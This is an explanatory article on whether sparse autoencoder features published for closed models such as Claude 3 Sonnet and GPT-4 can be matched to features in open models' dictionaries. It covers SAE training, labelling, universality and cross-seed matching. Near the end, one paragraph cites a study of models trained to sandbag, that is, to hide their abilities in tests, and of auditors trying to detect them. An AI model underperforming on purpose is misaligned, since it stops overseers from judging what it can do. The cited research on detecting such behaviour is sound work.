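# Matching sparse autoencoder features when one model's dictionary is closed

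## What outsiders can see of a closed dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next layer's activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, but looking at them one at a time rarely helps. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

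A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of many. The units are called features, and the full set is the dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. Anthropic and OpenAI have trained dictionaries on their commercial models and published selected features, but not the dictionaries' weights. Such a dictionary is closed, meaning that an outsider can read a feature's label and some of the passages that activate it, but cannot run the feature on a new sentence.

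The obvious way to check the companies' findings is to look for the same features in an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Meta's open Llama 3.1. They concede that, without access to Claude, they have to assume that features carry over from one model to another. How much the published evidence can support that assumption depends on what a feature is and which parts of it the companies show.

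### From activations to features

Sparse autoencoders are based on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that the network fits in more directions than that space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular and relying on few of them being present at once. If both hold, a token's activations should be roughly a sum of a few directions from a very long list.

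The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has two layers. Write **x** for the activations of one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the token's activations from the *F* features in the dictionary:

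$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower a loss, averaged over very many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the number and strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to error.

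An invented example with two-number activations shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The token "Gate" in "Golden Gate" has activation **x** = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features, "San Francisco" with direction (1, 0), "bridges" with direction (0, 1), and "Golden Gate Bridge" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder weights are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and their biases are 0, −2 and −0.5. The encoder computes −1, −1 and 4.5 before ReLU, so only "Golden Gate Bridge" is active, at 4.5. With no decoder bias, the reconstructed vector is (2.7, 3.6), the squared error is 0.25, and the loss with λ = 1 is 4.75. Activating "San Francisco" at 3 and "bridges" at 4 would reconstruct **x** perfectly but give a loss of 7, so training favours the single, more specific feature.

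The penalty also makes activations too weak. Setting "Golden Gate Bridge" to 5 would leave no error, but the loss would be 5, higher than the 4.75 for a weaker activation. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues list it among the defects of their method. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest encoder outputs for each token, a rule called TopK. Their encoder also has no separate bias after the weights, so the sums in the toy case become −1, 1 and 5. With *k* = 1, the feature stays on at 5 and the reconstruction is exact. An activation of 5 in one company's dictionary is therefore not in the same unit as an activation of 5 in another's.

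### How a feature gets its label

Training does not label the features. In the usual procedure, as Ronge and colleagues describe it, a second language model receives some passages on which a feature was active and produces a short description. This second model then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The label summarises when the feature is active but gives no information about how it affects the output of the model it came from.

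Different labellers may also describe the same feature differently. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries for open models, shows two machine-written labels for one feature of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with public weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the feature as instances of the word "windows", and GPT-4o mini described it as "mentions of windows in various contexts". The second label may refer to the thing rather than the word, so a search for matching labels might treat them as two features.

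Anthropic also had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly a thousand activations of each showcase feature. Templeton and colleagues print the rating scale in full. It runs from 0, where the description is unrelated to the context, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the activating text. Strong activations fitted the descriptions very well and weak ones less so. These ratings measure specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. Whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present proved much harder to measure. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues offer only a basic check, in which it fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

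Overly broad descriptions are a known source of bad labels. Gao and colleagues recall a feature from earlier OpenAI work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score because it covered every case where the feature fired, even though it also covered many where it did not. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

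Two features can also have labels too similar to tell them apart. In the appendix of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, one feature of the largest dictionary has a label about engineering viruses "to increase their transmissibility or virulence", and another has one about modifying viruses "to be more transmissible or deadly". These features have separate directions, but an outsider with an open feature about engineered viruses can't tell from the labels alone which one matches it.

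### What a published feature consists of

Besides the label, the most common evidence is a set of top-activating examples. Anthropic shows some of the 20 passages that activated a feature most. It took them from public collections, The Pile (without its books) and Common Crawl, rather than from its internal training data, so an outsider can feed the same kind of text to an open model. But these collections contain none of the conversations on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude, so the examples may misrepresent a feature that matters mainly in dialogue.

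A feature's top-activating examples can also mislead. In multiple dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a feature active on about a fifth of all tokens. Passages drawn at random from those that activate it appear unrelated, but its top examples are repetitive sequences such as dates, chapter numbers and chess notation, so a reader who saw only those might label it "repetition". Outsiders can see random examples for Claude 3 Sonnet's features, because the web edition of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper links each feature's number to a larger sample, taken at activation levels between zero and the feature's maximum. They don't have negative examples, which are similar passages that did not activate the feature.

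Outsiders can sometimes see a feature's activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active. Density helps rule out candidate matches, because a feature active on one token in five is unlikely to be the counterpart of one active on a few tokens in a million.

The last kind of evidence is steering. Anthropic's researchers set one feature to a fixed value while the model ran, left the rest of the activations unchanged, and published the answers. When they set the transit infrastructure feature to five times its highest observed activation, Claude's brief advice on getting to a grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge, an effect Anthropic demonstrated publicly as Golden Gate Claude. The published values are multiples of a maximum that only Anthropic can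 measure, so an outsider who repeats the experiment has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

The most serious gap is that outsiders cannot get a feature's activations on text they choose. Anthropic's researchers used such activations to interpret a code error feature that fired on a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in Python. The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo feature, and it fired on division by zero, which ruled out a feature only for typos in code. At each step the researchers wrote text that would separate two readings. Someone with only the top-activating examples has to guess which reading is right.

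The feature's direction is also missing, but it would be of limited use by itself. Its numbers refer to the axes of Claude's activation space, and Llama's space has different axes and possibly a different number of them (Anthropic does not report the size of its model). To translate between the two, an outsider would need activations from both models on the same text, which raises the first problem again.

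The published features are only part of the dictionary. The appendix of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper lists about ninety safety-related features, while the largest dictionary has room for 33,554,432. A larger dictionary often splits a feature that a smaller one keeps whole. For example, one "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. So an open feature that seems to match a published one may match an unpublished neighbour better.

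### The closed dictionaries, 2024 to 2026

| Published | Closed model | Source of the features | What the company made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Three sparse autoencoders at the middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features | Labels, top and sampled passages, maps of neighbouring features, steering results |
| 6 June 2024 | GPT-4 | Sparse autoencoders, the largest with 16 million features, five-sixths of the way through the model | A viewer with activating passages, and the training code |
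| 27 March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A cross-layer transcoder | Graphs of the features at work on chosen prompts |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | A sparse autoencoder | Selected features, among them those tied to misaligned personas |
| 2025 and 2026 | Models with system cards | Varies | Single features, as evidence about one model's behaviour |

Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, left units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer, citing safety and competition. They do report statistics for the dictionaries. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. The paper is also available as a PDF, but only the web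 edition includes the interactive feature pages, which show the sampled passages.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) announced a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which anyone can run, but only a feature viewer for GPT-4. The announcement itself prints one GPT-4 feature, labelled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed", with five passages. Outsiders can see other GPT-4 features only through the viewer. OpenAI warned that many features activate with no clear pattern, and that it had no good way to check an interpretation. Gao and colleagues add that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. Their autoencoders also worked on stretches of only 64 tokens, which they suspect is too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

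The Claude 3.5 Haiku features come from a cross-layer transcoder, not a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately, with a transcoder that learns to approximate what those blocks compute. Its features can therefore serve as steps in a traced computation, which the researchers draw as an attribution graph. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, noted the method paper and its application to Claude 3.5 Haiku on the date given in the table. Outsiders can see more than a feature's label, because the graphs show it in context on a few prompts, but they can't see the full dictionary.

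The features disclosed for GPT-4o and in system cards, the documents that companies issue alongside new models, are an even narrower selection. Companies report these features because they relate to a particular concern about the model, as with the persona features OpenAI found in GPT-4o. They are therefore a poor sample for any claim about how many features two models share.

### The open dictionaries and Neuronpedia

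Many dictionaries for open models, by contrast, are public. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) provides weights, training code and feature displays for every layer of that model. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models and later Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope covers models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Goodfire released dictionaries for two Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and the 70B model is much larger than most models with open dictionaries.

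Most outsiders encounter these dictionaries on Neuronpedia. Its *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page hosts a dictionary of about 131,000 features from September 2025. Visitors can search the feature labels, or enter a passage and see which features respond to it. No one outside Anthropic can do the second kind of search for Claude. The site also offers steering, and each feature's page lists other features with similar directions. Neuronpedia does not run every dictionary it hosts. On its *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page, which covers an older set from December 2023, inference is not enabled, though visitors may request it. Because the weights are public, anyone with a suitable computer can still run that dictionary at home.

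A researcher trying to match a closed feature to an open one can measure nearly anything about the open feature, including its negative examples and neighbours, but can see only a fixed set of evidence that someone else chose about the closed one.

### Three senses of "the same feature"

A claim that Llama has Claude's code error feature could mean three things. The two features could respond to the same text (sameness of response). They could change the output in the same way when someone turns them up or down (sameness of effect). Or they could play the same part in the two models' computation, with the same kinds of inputs feeding them and the same kinds of later steps depending on them (sameness of role).

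Bricken and colleagues say that in a useful dictionary, people should be able to interpret both the conditions under which a feature is active and its downstream effects, and the two interpretations should agree. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond to something consistently "and then have no function". On two prompts, they compared how active each feature was with how much the output changed when they removed it, and found a correlation of only about 0.12. Two prompts are very few, but on those prompts a feature's activity was a poor guide to its importance for the answer.

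Anthropic showed how the code error feature affects Claude's output, as well as which inputs activate it. When the researchers turned the feature up on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. These results are good evidence that the label fits the feature's effect.

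Steering is weaker evidence about a feature's role. Interesting results typically required values outside the range that the feature reached on ordinary text, and the researchers often turned features on in contexts where they would have been inactive. Such steering shows what the model can do with a direction, which may differ from what it normally does with it. Establishing a feature's role requires evidence from the model's normal operation. Anthropic has some evidence of this kind for a feature that fires on the names of functions that perform addition. When Claude had to execute a block of code that used such a function, the feature was among the ten with the largest estimated contribution to the answer. The Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs provide more extensive evidence. Anthropic reports that when the model has to give the opposite of "small", the same features for smallness and oppositeness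 activate across several languages and lead to a concept of largeness, which the model then puts into the language of the question.

Labels and example passages provide evidence about a feature's response, and steering demonstrations provide evidence about its effect. Only the graphs and a few single studies provide much evidence about its role, and they cover a small number of prompts. A researcher who matches two labels and concludes that two models compute something in the same way is drawing a conclusion about role from evidence about response.

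### Strong and weak universality

Every attempt to find a closed feature in an open model assumes some form of universality, the hypothesis that different models learn the same or similar features. Ronge and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version, following a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves. In the strong version, all models necessarily converge on the same fundamental units of computation. In the weak version, features depend on the task, the training data and the architecture, and models that are alike in these respects learn similar features because similar solutions are best for them.

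If the strong version were true, a feature in Claude would also exist in any capable model, and an outsider would only have to find it. Few matching studies need to claim that much. Ronge and colleagues adopt the weak version and treat their Llama results as indicative of Anthropic's, "if not representative". That is a reasonable working assumption, but Claude and Llama differ in training data, in fine-tuning and very likely in size, and weak universality allows models that differ in these ways to have different features. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence against Anthropic's original finding.

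Universality is also a hypothesis about models, but an outsider compares dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature seems to depend on how often it appears in the training text, relative to the size of the dictionary. In each of their three runs, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a threshold frequency slightly below one over the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is somewhat rarer than once in 12 million tokens. The same rule may not hold for a Llama dictionary of 131,000 features, but if it did, the threshold would be near once in 131,000 tokens. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would then probably have a feature in Anthropic's dictionary but not in the open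 Llama dictionary, even if the two models represented it identically.

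## How well features match when both dictionaries are open

A researcher with two open dictionaries can run both on the same text and compare every activation. Matching is harder when one dictionary is closed, so the results with open dictionaries set an upper limit on how well it can work. If two features fail to match with all the evidence available, a label and a handful of passages will not reliably match them either.

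### Correlating activations

The researcher first feeds the same text to both models and records every feature's activation on every token. Each feature then has a long list of numbers, most of them zero. If feature *i* of dictionary A has activation *a*ᵢ(*t*) on token *t*, and feature *j* of dictionary B has activation *b*ⱼ(*t*), their Pearson correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)(b_j(t)-\bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_j(t)-\bar b_j)^2}}$$

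where the bars mark averages over all tokens. The value is 1 when the two features rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

Correlation suits dictionaries from different sources. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten doesn't change its correlation with another feature, so it doesn't matter that two training methods produce activations in different units. Correlation also compares features by their activations on tokens rather than by their directions, so the two models need no common axes. But the tokens have to correspond. For this reason, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared only models that share a tokenizer, while later work aligns the text across tokenizers.

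With a correlation for every pair, the researcher still has to decide which pairs count as matches. Take two invented dictionaries of three features each:

| | B1: famous bridges | B2: San Francisco landmarks | B3: weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1: Golden Gate Bridge** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2: suspension bridges** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **A3: fog** | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The simplest rule matches each feature in A to the feature in B with which it correlates most. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and B2 is left unmatched. The average correlation is 0.70.

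One-to-one assignment gives each feature a different partner and maximizes the total score. With three features in each dictionary, there are six possible assignments. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives 1.55, but pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 2.00, the highest of the six. The Golden Gate Bridge feature gets its second-best match because the suspension bridge feature has no good alternative to B1. The average drops to 0.67, and it can never exceed the best-partner average. Dictionaries with tens of thousands of features have too many assignments to list, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without listing them.

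Both rules pair "fog" with "weather" at 0.35 because no better match is available. Researchers therefore set a threshold, often 0.7, and count only the pairs above it. A stricter option is to keep only pairs in which each feature is the other's best match. That would keep A1 with B1 but also "fog" with "weather", so the threshold is still needed.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Conditions for matching are best when both dictionaries are trained on the same model and the same text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, created such pairs by changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. If a model had one true list of features and training reliably found it, the two dictionaries would differ only in the order of their features.

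Because both dictionaries describe the same activation space, Paulo and Belrose could compare weights instead of activations. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The similarities fell into two distinct clusters, one high and one low, which this threshold separates.

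On Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30%. Training more dictionaries on Pythia slowly raised the share of features with a match. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of one dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

At least some unmatched features are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label the features of two dictionaries, then tested whether each label predicted which of 200 passages activated its feature. Shared features scored higher on average, but one unmatched feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87, well above the average of 0.72. The algorithm had to pair it with a feature in the other dictionary, but that feature had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label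 about characters inside longer words. Someone studying the same model with only the second dictionary might therefore find no sign of the legal-citation feature that is clear in the first.

The training method makes a large difference. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on activation strength, the kind Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, shared more features across seeds than TopK dictionaries, the kind OpenAI used for GPT-4. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries trained with the penalty, found more than 90% of features in common. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and the largest closed ones are over a hundred times the size of the Llama dictionary in this test. Anthropic's training method should therefore increase overlap while the size of its dictionaries reduces it, and outsiders can't measure which effect is larger.

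### The most important features match worst

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features that matter most to the model recur less reliably than features overall. They set each feature to zero and ranked the features by how much worse the model became at predicting text. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, only 5 to 11% of the top 50 features had a counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with 47 to 63% of the dictionary as a whole.

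The cause is a few enormous values, called massive activations, that many models produce at certain tokens, often the first. In the middle layers of the models tested, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. A TopK dictionary has many equally good ways to reconstruct that direction.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0, 0) and a token has strength 10 along it. One feature with that direction and an activation of 10 rebuilds the token exactly. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of about 8.3, also rebuild it exactly, because their second components cancel. A dictionary from another seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. The cosine similarity between a feature from the first pair and one from the second is 0.36, so they don't match, although both pairs rebuild the same token. Removing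 one feature from a pair also breaks the cancellation, which is why these features look so important.

TopK limits the number of active features but not their strength, so it doesn't favor the single feature. Penalizing strength favors the single feature, whose strength is 10, over the alternative, at 16.7. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in reconstruction quality. They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised top-50 sharing in the affected models to between 73% and 99.5%.

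This explains one particular failure and is a reason for caution when selecting features from a TopK dictionary by how much damage their removal causes. It doesn't explain low sharing in general, because the sharing rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68% even without the dominant direction. Those figures are higher than the 30% for Llama 3 8B partly because the criterion was easier, since only the decoder directions had to agree, and partly because the dictionaries were much smaller.

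### Dictionaries for different models

Comparing different models adds a second source of disagreement. Lan and colleagues matched each feature in one model to the feature in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They did this for eight pairs of models, including Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly within each model. One of their measures correlates the distances between all features in the first dictionary with the distances between their partners in the second. If "king" lies near "queen" and far from "carburettor" in both models, the score is high, even if the feature directions in the two models are unrelated.

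They report high similarity between middle layers compared with random pairings. But they first removed features that were most active on punctuation, spaces and padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens. In the main results, they also removed cases where several features were matched to the same partner. The finding is good evidence that the remaining pairs have a similar layout, but it gives little evidence of how many features have a partner.

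The most useful figures come from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained a separate dictionary of 32,768 features on each of four open models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, all with between one and two billion parameters. When every feature could be matched to its best partner in another model's dictionary, the median correlation was 0.45, with medians for individual pairs of models between 0.40 and 0.51. The same procedure gave 0.77 for two dictionaries trained on one Qwen model that differed only in random seed, though only one such pair was tested. Matching the raw numbers in the models' activations, without dictionaries, gave 0.14.

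A typical feature's best counterpart in another model correlates with it at about 0.45, even when the researcher can search the whole dictionary. The median pair matched this way shared 15 of its 50 strongest positions in the text, compared with almost none expected by chance. But a feature and its best available match can still differ on most of their top examples, even in the same text. An outsider studying Claude has fewer examples, and they may come from a different corpus.

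The low correlations could mean that the models represent different things, or that separate training runs divide similar things differently. Ognev and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. They trained one dictionary for all four models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is the same feature for all of them. About half the time, training selects the active features using all four models together. Otherwise it uses one model chosen at random, so that the dictionary will also work with a single model. Training also requires each model's feature activations to help reconstruct the other models' activations.

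This shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as the four separate ones. With each model running alone, a feature's activations in two models had a median correlation of 0.79, slightly higher than for two seeds of one model. That correlation is weaker evidence of similarity between the models than the small loss in reconstruction, because the training directly rewards agreement. If the four models had represented very different things, forcing them to use one list of features should have worsened reconstruction more.

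A further experiment froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a model absent from the original training. Models added this way reached about the same correlation with the others. However, they were trained to use features learned from the original models, so this test also puts some pressure on the models to agree.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) from one model's activations to another's, and used it to transfer a dictionary's weights. Initializing a larger model's dictionary with weights transferred from a small model's could halve the compute needed to train it. They conclude that small and large models have highly similar representation spaces, although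 some kinds of feature transferred better than others.

Outsiders can't use either method on Claude or GPT-4. Shared features also matched better in what activates them than in how they affect the output. Ognev and colleagues scored how clearly a label picked out a shared feature's activations, and these scores correlated at about 0.93 across models. Scores that tested the label against the feature's influence on the output correlated at only 0.37.

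### Splitting and absorption

Two dictionaries can also cover the same concept with different numbers of features. The simplest case is feature splitting. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco feature split into eleven features in the largest dictionary.

A simple calculation shows what splitting does to correlations. Suppose a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, always at the same strength. In another dictionary, *n* narrower features divide those tokens equally, and no two are active at once. Each narrow feature is active on a share *q* = *p*/*n*, and its correlation with the broad one is

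$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where the approximation holds for rare features. With two narrow features the correlation is about 0.71, just over the usual threshold. With eleven it is 0.30, well under it. Added together, the eleven would match the broad feature perfectly, but a one-to-one assignment pairs it with one of them and leaves the other ten to find partners elsewhere. The method then reports eleven poor matches where both dictionaries have the concept in full.

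Absorption is a less obvious problem. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But if the "lion" feature's direction also includes some of the "starts with L" direction, it can reconstruct the token's activation by itself, with one fewer active feature. Training for sparsity rewards this, so the general feature ends up active on words starting with L except "lion" and any others that have their own features.

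Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured a similar case in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" caught 88% to 100% of the examples in each of four groups, those beginning "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still caught all of the "ah" group but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as", each of which now had its own feature.

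An exception of this kind may lower a correlation over a large corpus only slightly. If a feature loses a fifth of its tokens, its correlation with its intact counterpart is still about 0.89 under the same simple assumptions. The exception does more harm in a test with a few passages. If the published examples for a closed feature happen to include the exceptions, the open feature does not activate on them, and the researcher may reject the right match.

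Absorption is probably not the main reason dictionaries trained from different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with longer training, whereas the overlap between their seeds increased. They also found no absorption in their own dictionaries, although the test they used was designed for a different part of the model.

### Is there a true list of features?

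Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activation space, and not a complete list of the features the model really uses. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They suppose that a fixed set of "atomic" features exists and ask what a dictionary too small to hold them all would learn. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of texts in which atom *i* is present, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. A dictionary of size *m* has room for only the first *m*, and the combined frequency of the rest is

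$$T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

They prove that, under certain conditions, the dictionary recovers every atom with *p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*), where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. The dictionary recovers common atoms first, and a bigger dictionary also recovers rarer ones. The conditions include that the dictionary uses a suitable number of active features and that no two atoms always occur together.

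The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match at every larger size. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return when the dictionary is large enough, and the feature for the prefix "a" did return. This pattern of loss and return disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest, so part of what researchers call splitting may result from allowing too few active features.

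These results make scepticism about all features hard to defend, but they don't overturn the seed experiments. An embedding of a whole text differs from the activations at each token inside a language model, and even here about 30% of the directions failed to persist. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist, and in the Pythia experiments, too, the features that fired most often were the ones that recurred in all nine dictionaries. An outsider therefore has better odds of matching a common concept than a rare one.

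### What a missing match means

Whichever view of atomic features is right, a failed match is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. In the seed experiments, both dictionaries describe the same model, so a missing concept can't explain any of the unmatched features.

If the 30% figure for Llama 3 8B is a rough guide, a failed search is only weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Suppose a researcher thinks an open model is equally likely to have or lack a concept. Assume that a search fails 70% of the time if the model has the concept and always fails if it doesn't. After a failure, the probability that the model lacks the concept is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 59%, up from 50%. A search between different models probably succeeds less often, which would make a failure even weaker evidence.

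The calculation is crude because a feature without a close match may still have several partial matches that together cover its concept, which is a reason to look at more than one candidate. To find out whether the model represents the concept at all, a researcher would do better to train a linear probe on text with and without the concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, so it doesn't require a dictionary.

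### A blind test for partial evidence

Comparisons between open dictionaries give an upper limit on how well features can be matched, but they don't show how close matching from labels and examples comes to that limit. To measure that, researchers could treat one of two open dictionaries as if it were closed. The person or program doing the matching would see only what a company usually publishes about each hidden feature, and would either pick a counterpart in the other dictionary or declare that there is none. The researchers would then check the answers against the activation correlations.

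Suppose the test includes 100 hidden features, of which 40 have a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7. The matcher names a partner for 60 features and gets 24 right. It has found 60% of the real matches, but only 40% of its claims are correct. Readers of a matching study need the second number, and leaving features without partners out of the test would inflate it. Giving partial credit as well would be fairer because of splitting. If the best available partner correlates at 0.45 and the matcher picks one at 0.36, it has reached 80% of the best possible correlation.

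Matching features between two seeds of one model would be too easy a test for claims about Claude and Llama, and matching two dictionaries from the same collection might be as well. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which probably inflated the results of an earlier study that matched Gemma Scope features across layers.

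Another version of the test could use Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B. The company offered features for this model through an API, a hosted service that programs can query, and also released a dictionary's weights. An API user has more access than an outsider but less than an owner, because they can try new text but can't inspect the weights. Anyone combining the two sources should first check that they use the same dictionary, by running identical text through both and comparing activations feature by feature. Comparing only the most active features in a conversation is a weaker check, because the same dictionary can produce different rankings if the two sources add up activations over the tokens differently.

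Some existing experiments come close to the blind test. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) ran the steps in reverse order. They matched features between layers of one model using activations, had a language model describe the two features in each pair separately, and then asked it whether the descriptions meant the same. The language model judged 68% of their method's matches similar for neighbouring layers of GPT-2, but only 23% between layers 5 and 11. The experiment can't show whether a low score comes from wrong matches or wrong descriptions, but it suggests that labels will often disagree even for features matched by activations.

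Cao and colleagues also used features whose exact behaviour they could plot, such as one that responds to sums whose first number is 5. For these features, volunteers ranked the candidate matches without knowing which method had proposed them. A label like "addition" would fit many of these features equally well, so they would be a hard and useful part of a blind test.

It matters whether the people testing a technique already know the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find out which of five models had been trained to hide their abilities in tests. Without knowing the answers, the team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Several other techniques, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, with the answers known, but they warn that this is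 not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked blind. The same caution applies to a researcher who looks in Llama for a feature that Anthropic has already described.

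## Claude 3 Sonnet's published labels searched for in Llama

The quickest way to look for one of Claude's features in Llama is to compare the labels Anthropic published in 2024 with the Llama labels on Neuronpedia. This requires little computing power and no access to Claude, but it depends on accurate labels for both models, and the evidence that the labels are accurate is mixed for both.

### What Claude's labels describe

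Templeton and colleagues tested four labels in detail: "Golden Gate Bridge", "Brain sciences", "Monuments and popular tourist attractions" and "Transit infrastructure". They chose features with straightforward meanings so that an automated test would be reliable, and they say the four do not represent the whole dictionary. On their scale from 0 to 3, a score of 1 means the feature is only vaguely related to the context, or is related to something far from the highlighted words. A score of 2 means the feature is loosely related to the highlighted words, or is related to nearby text.

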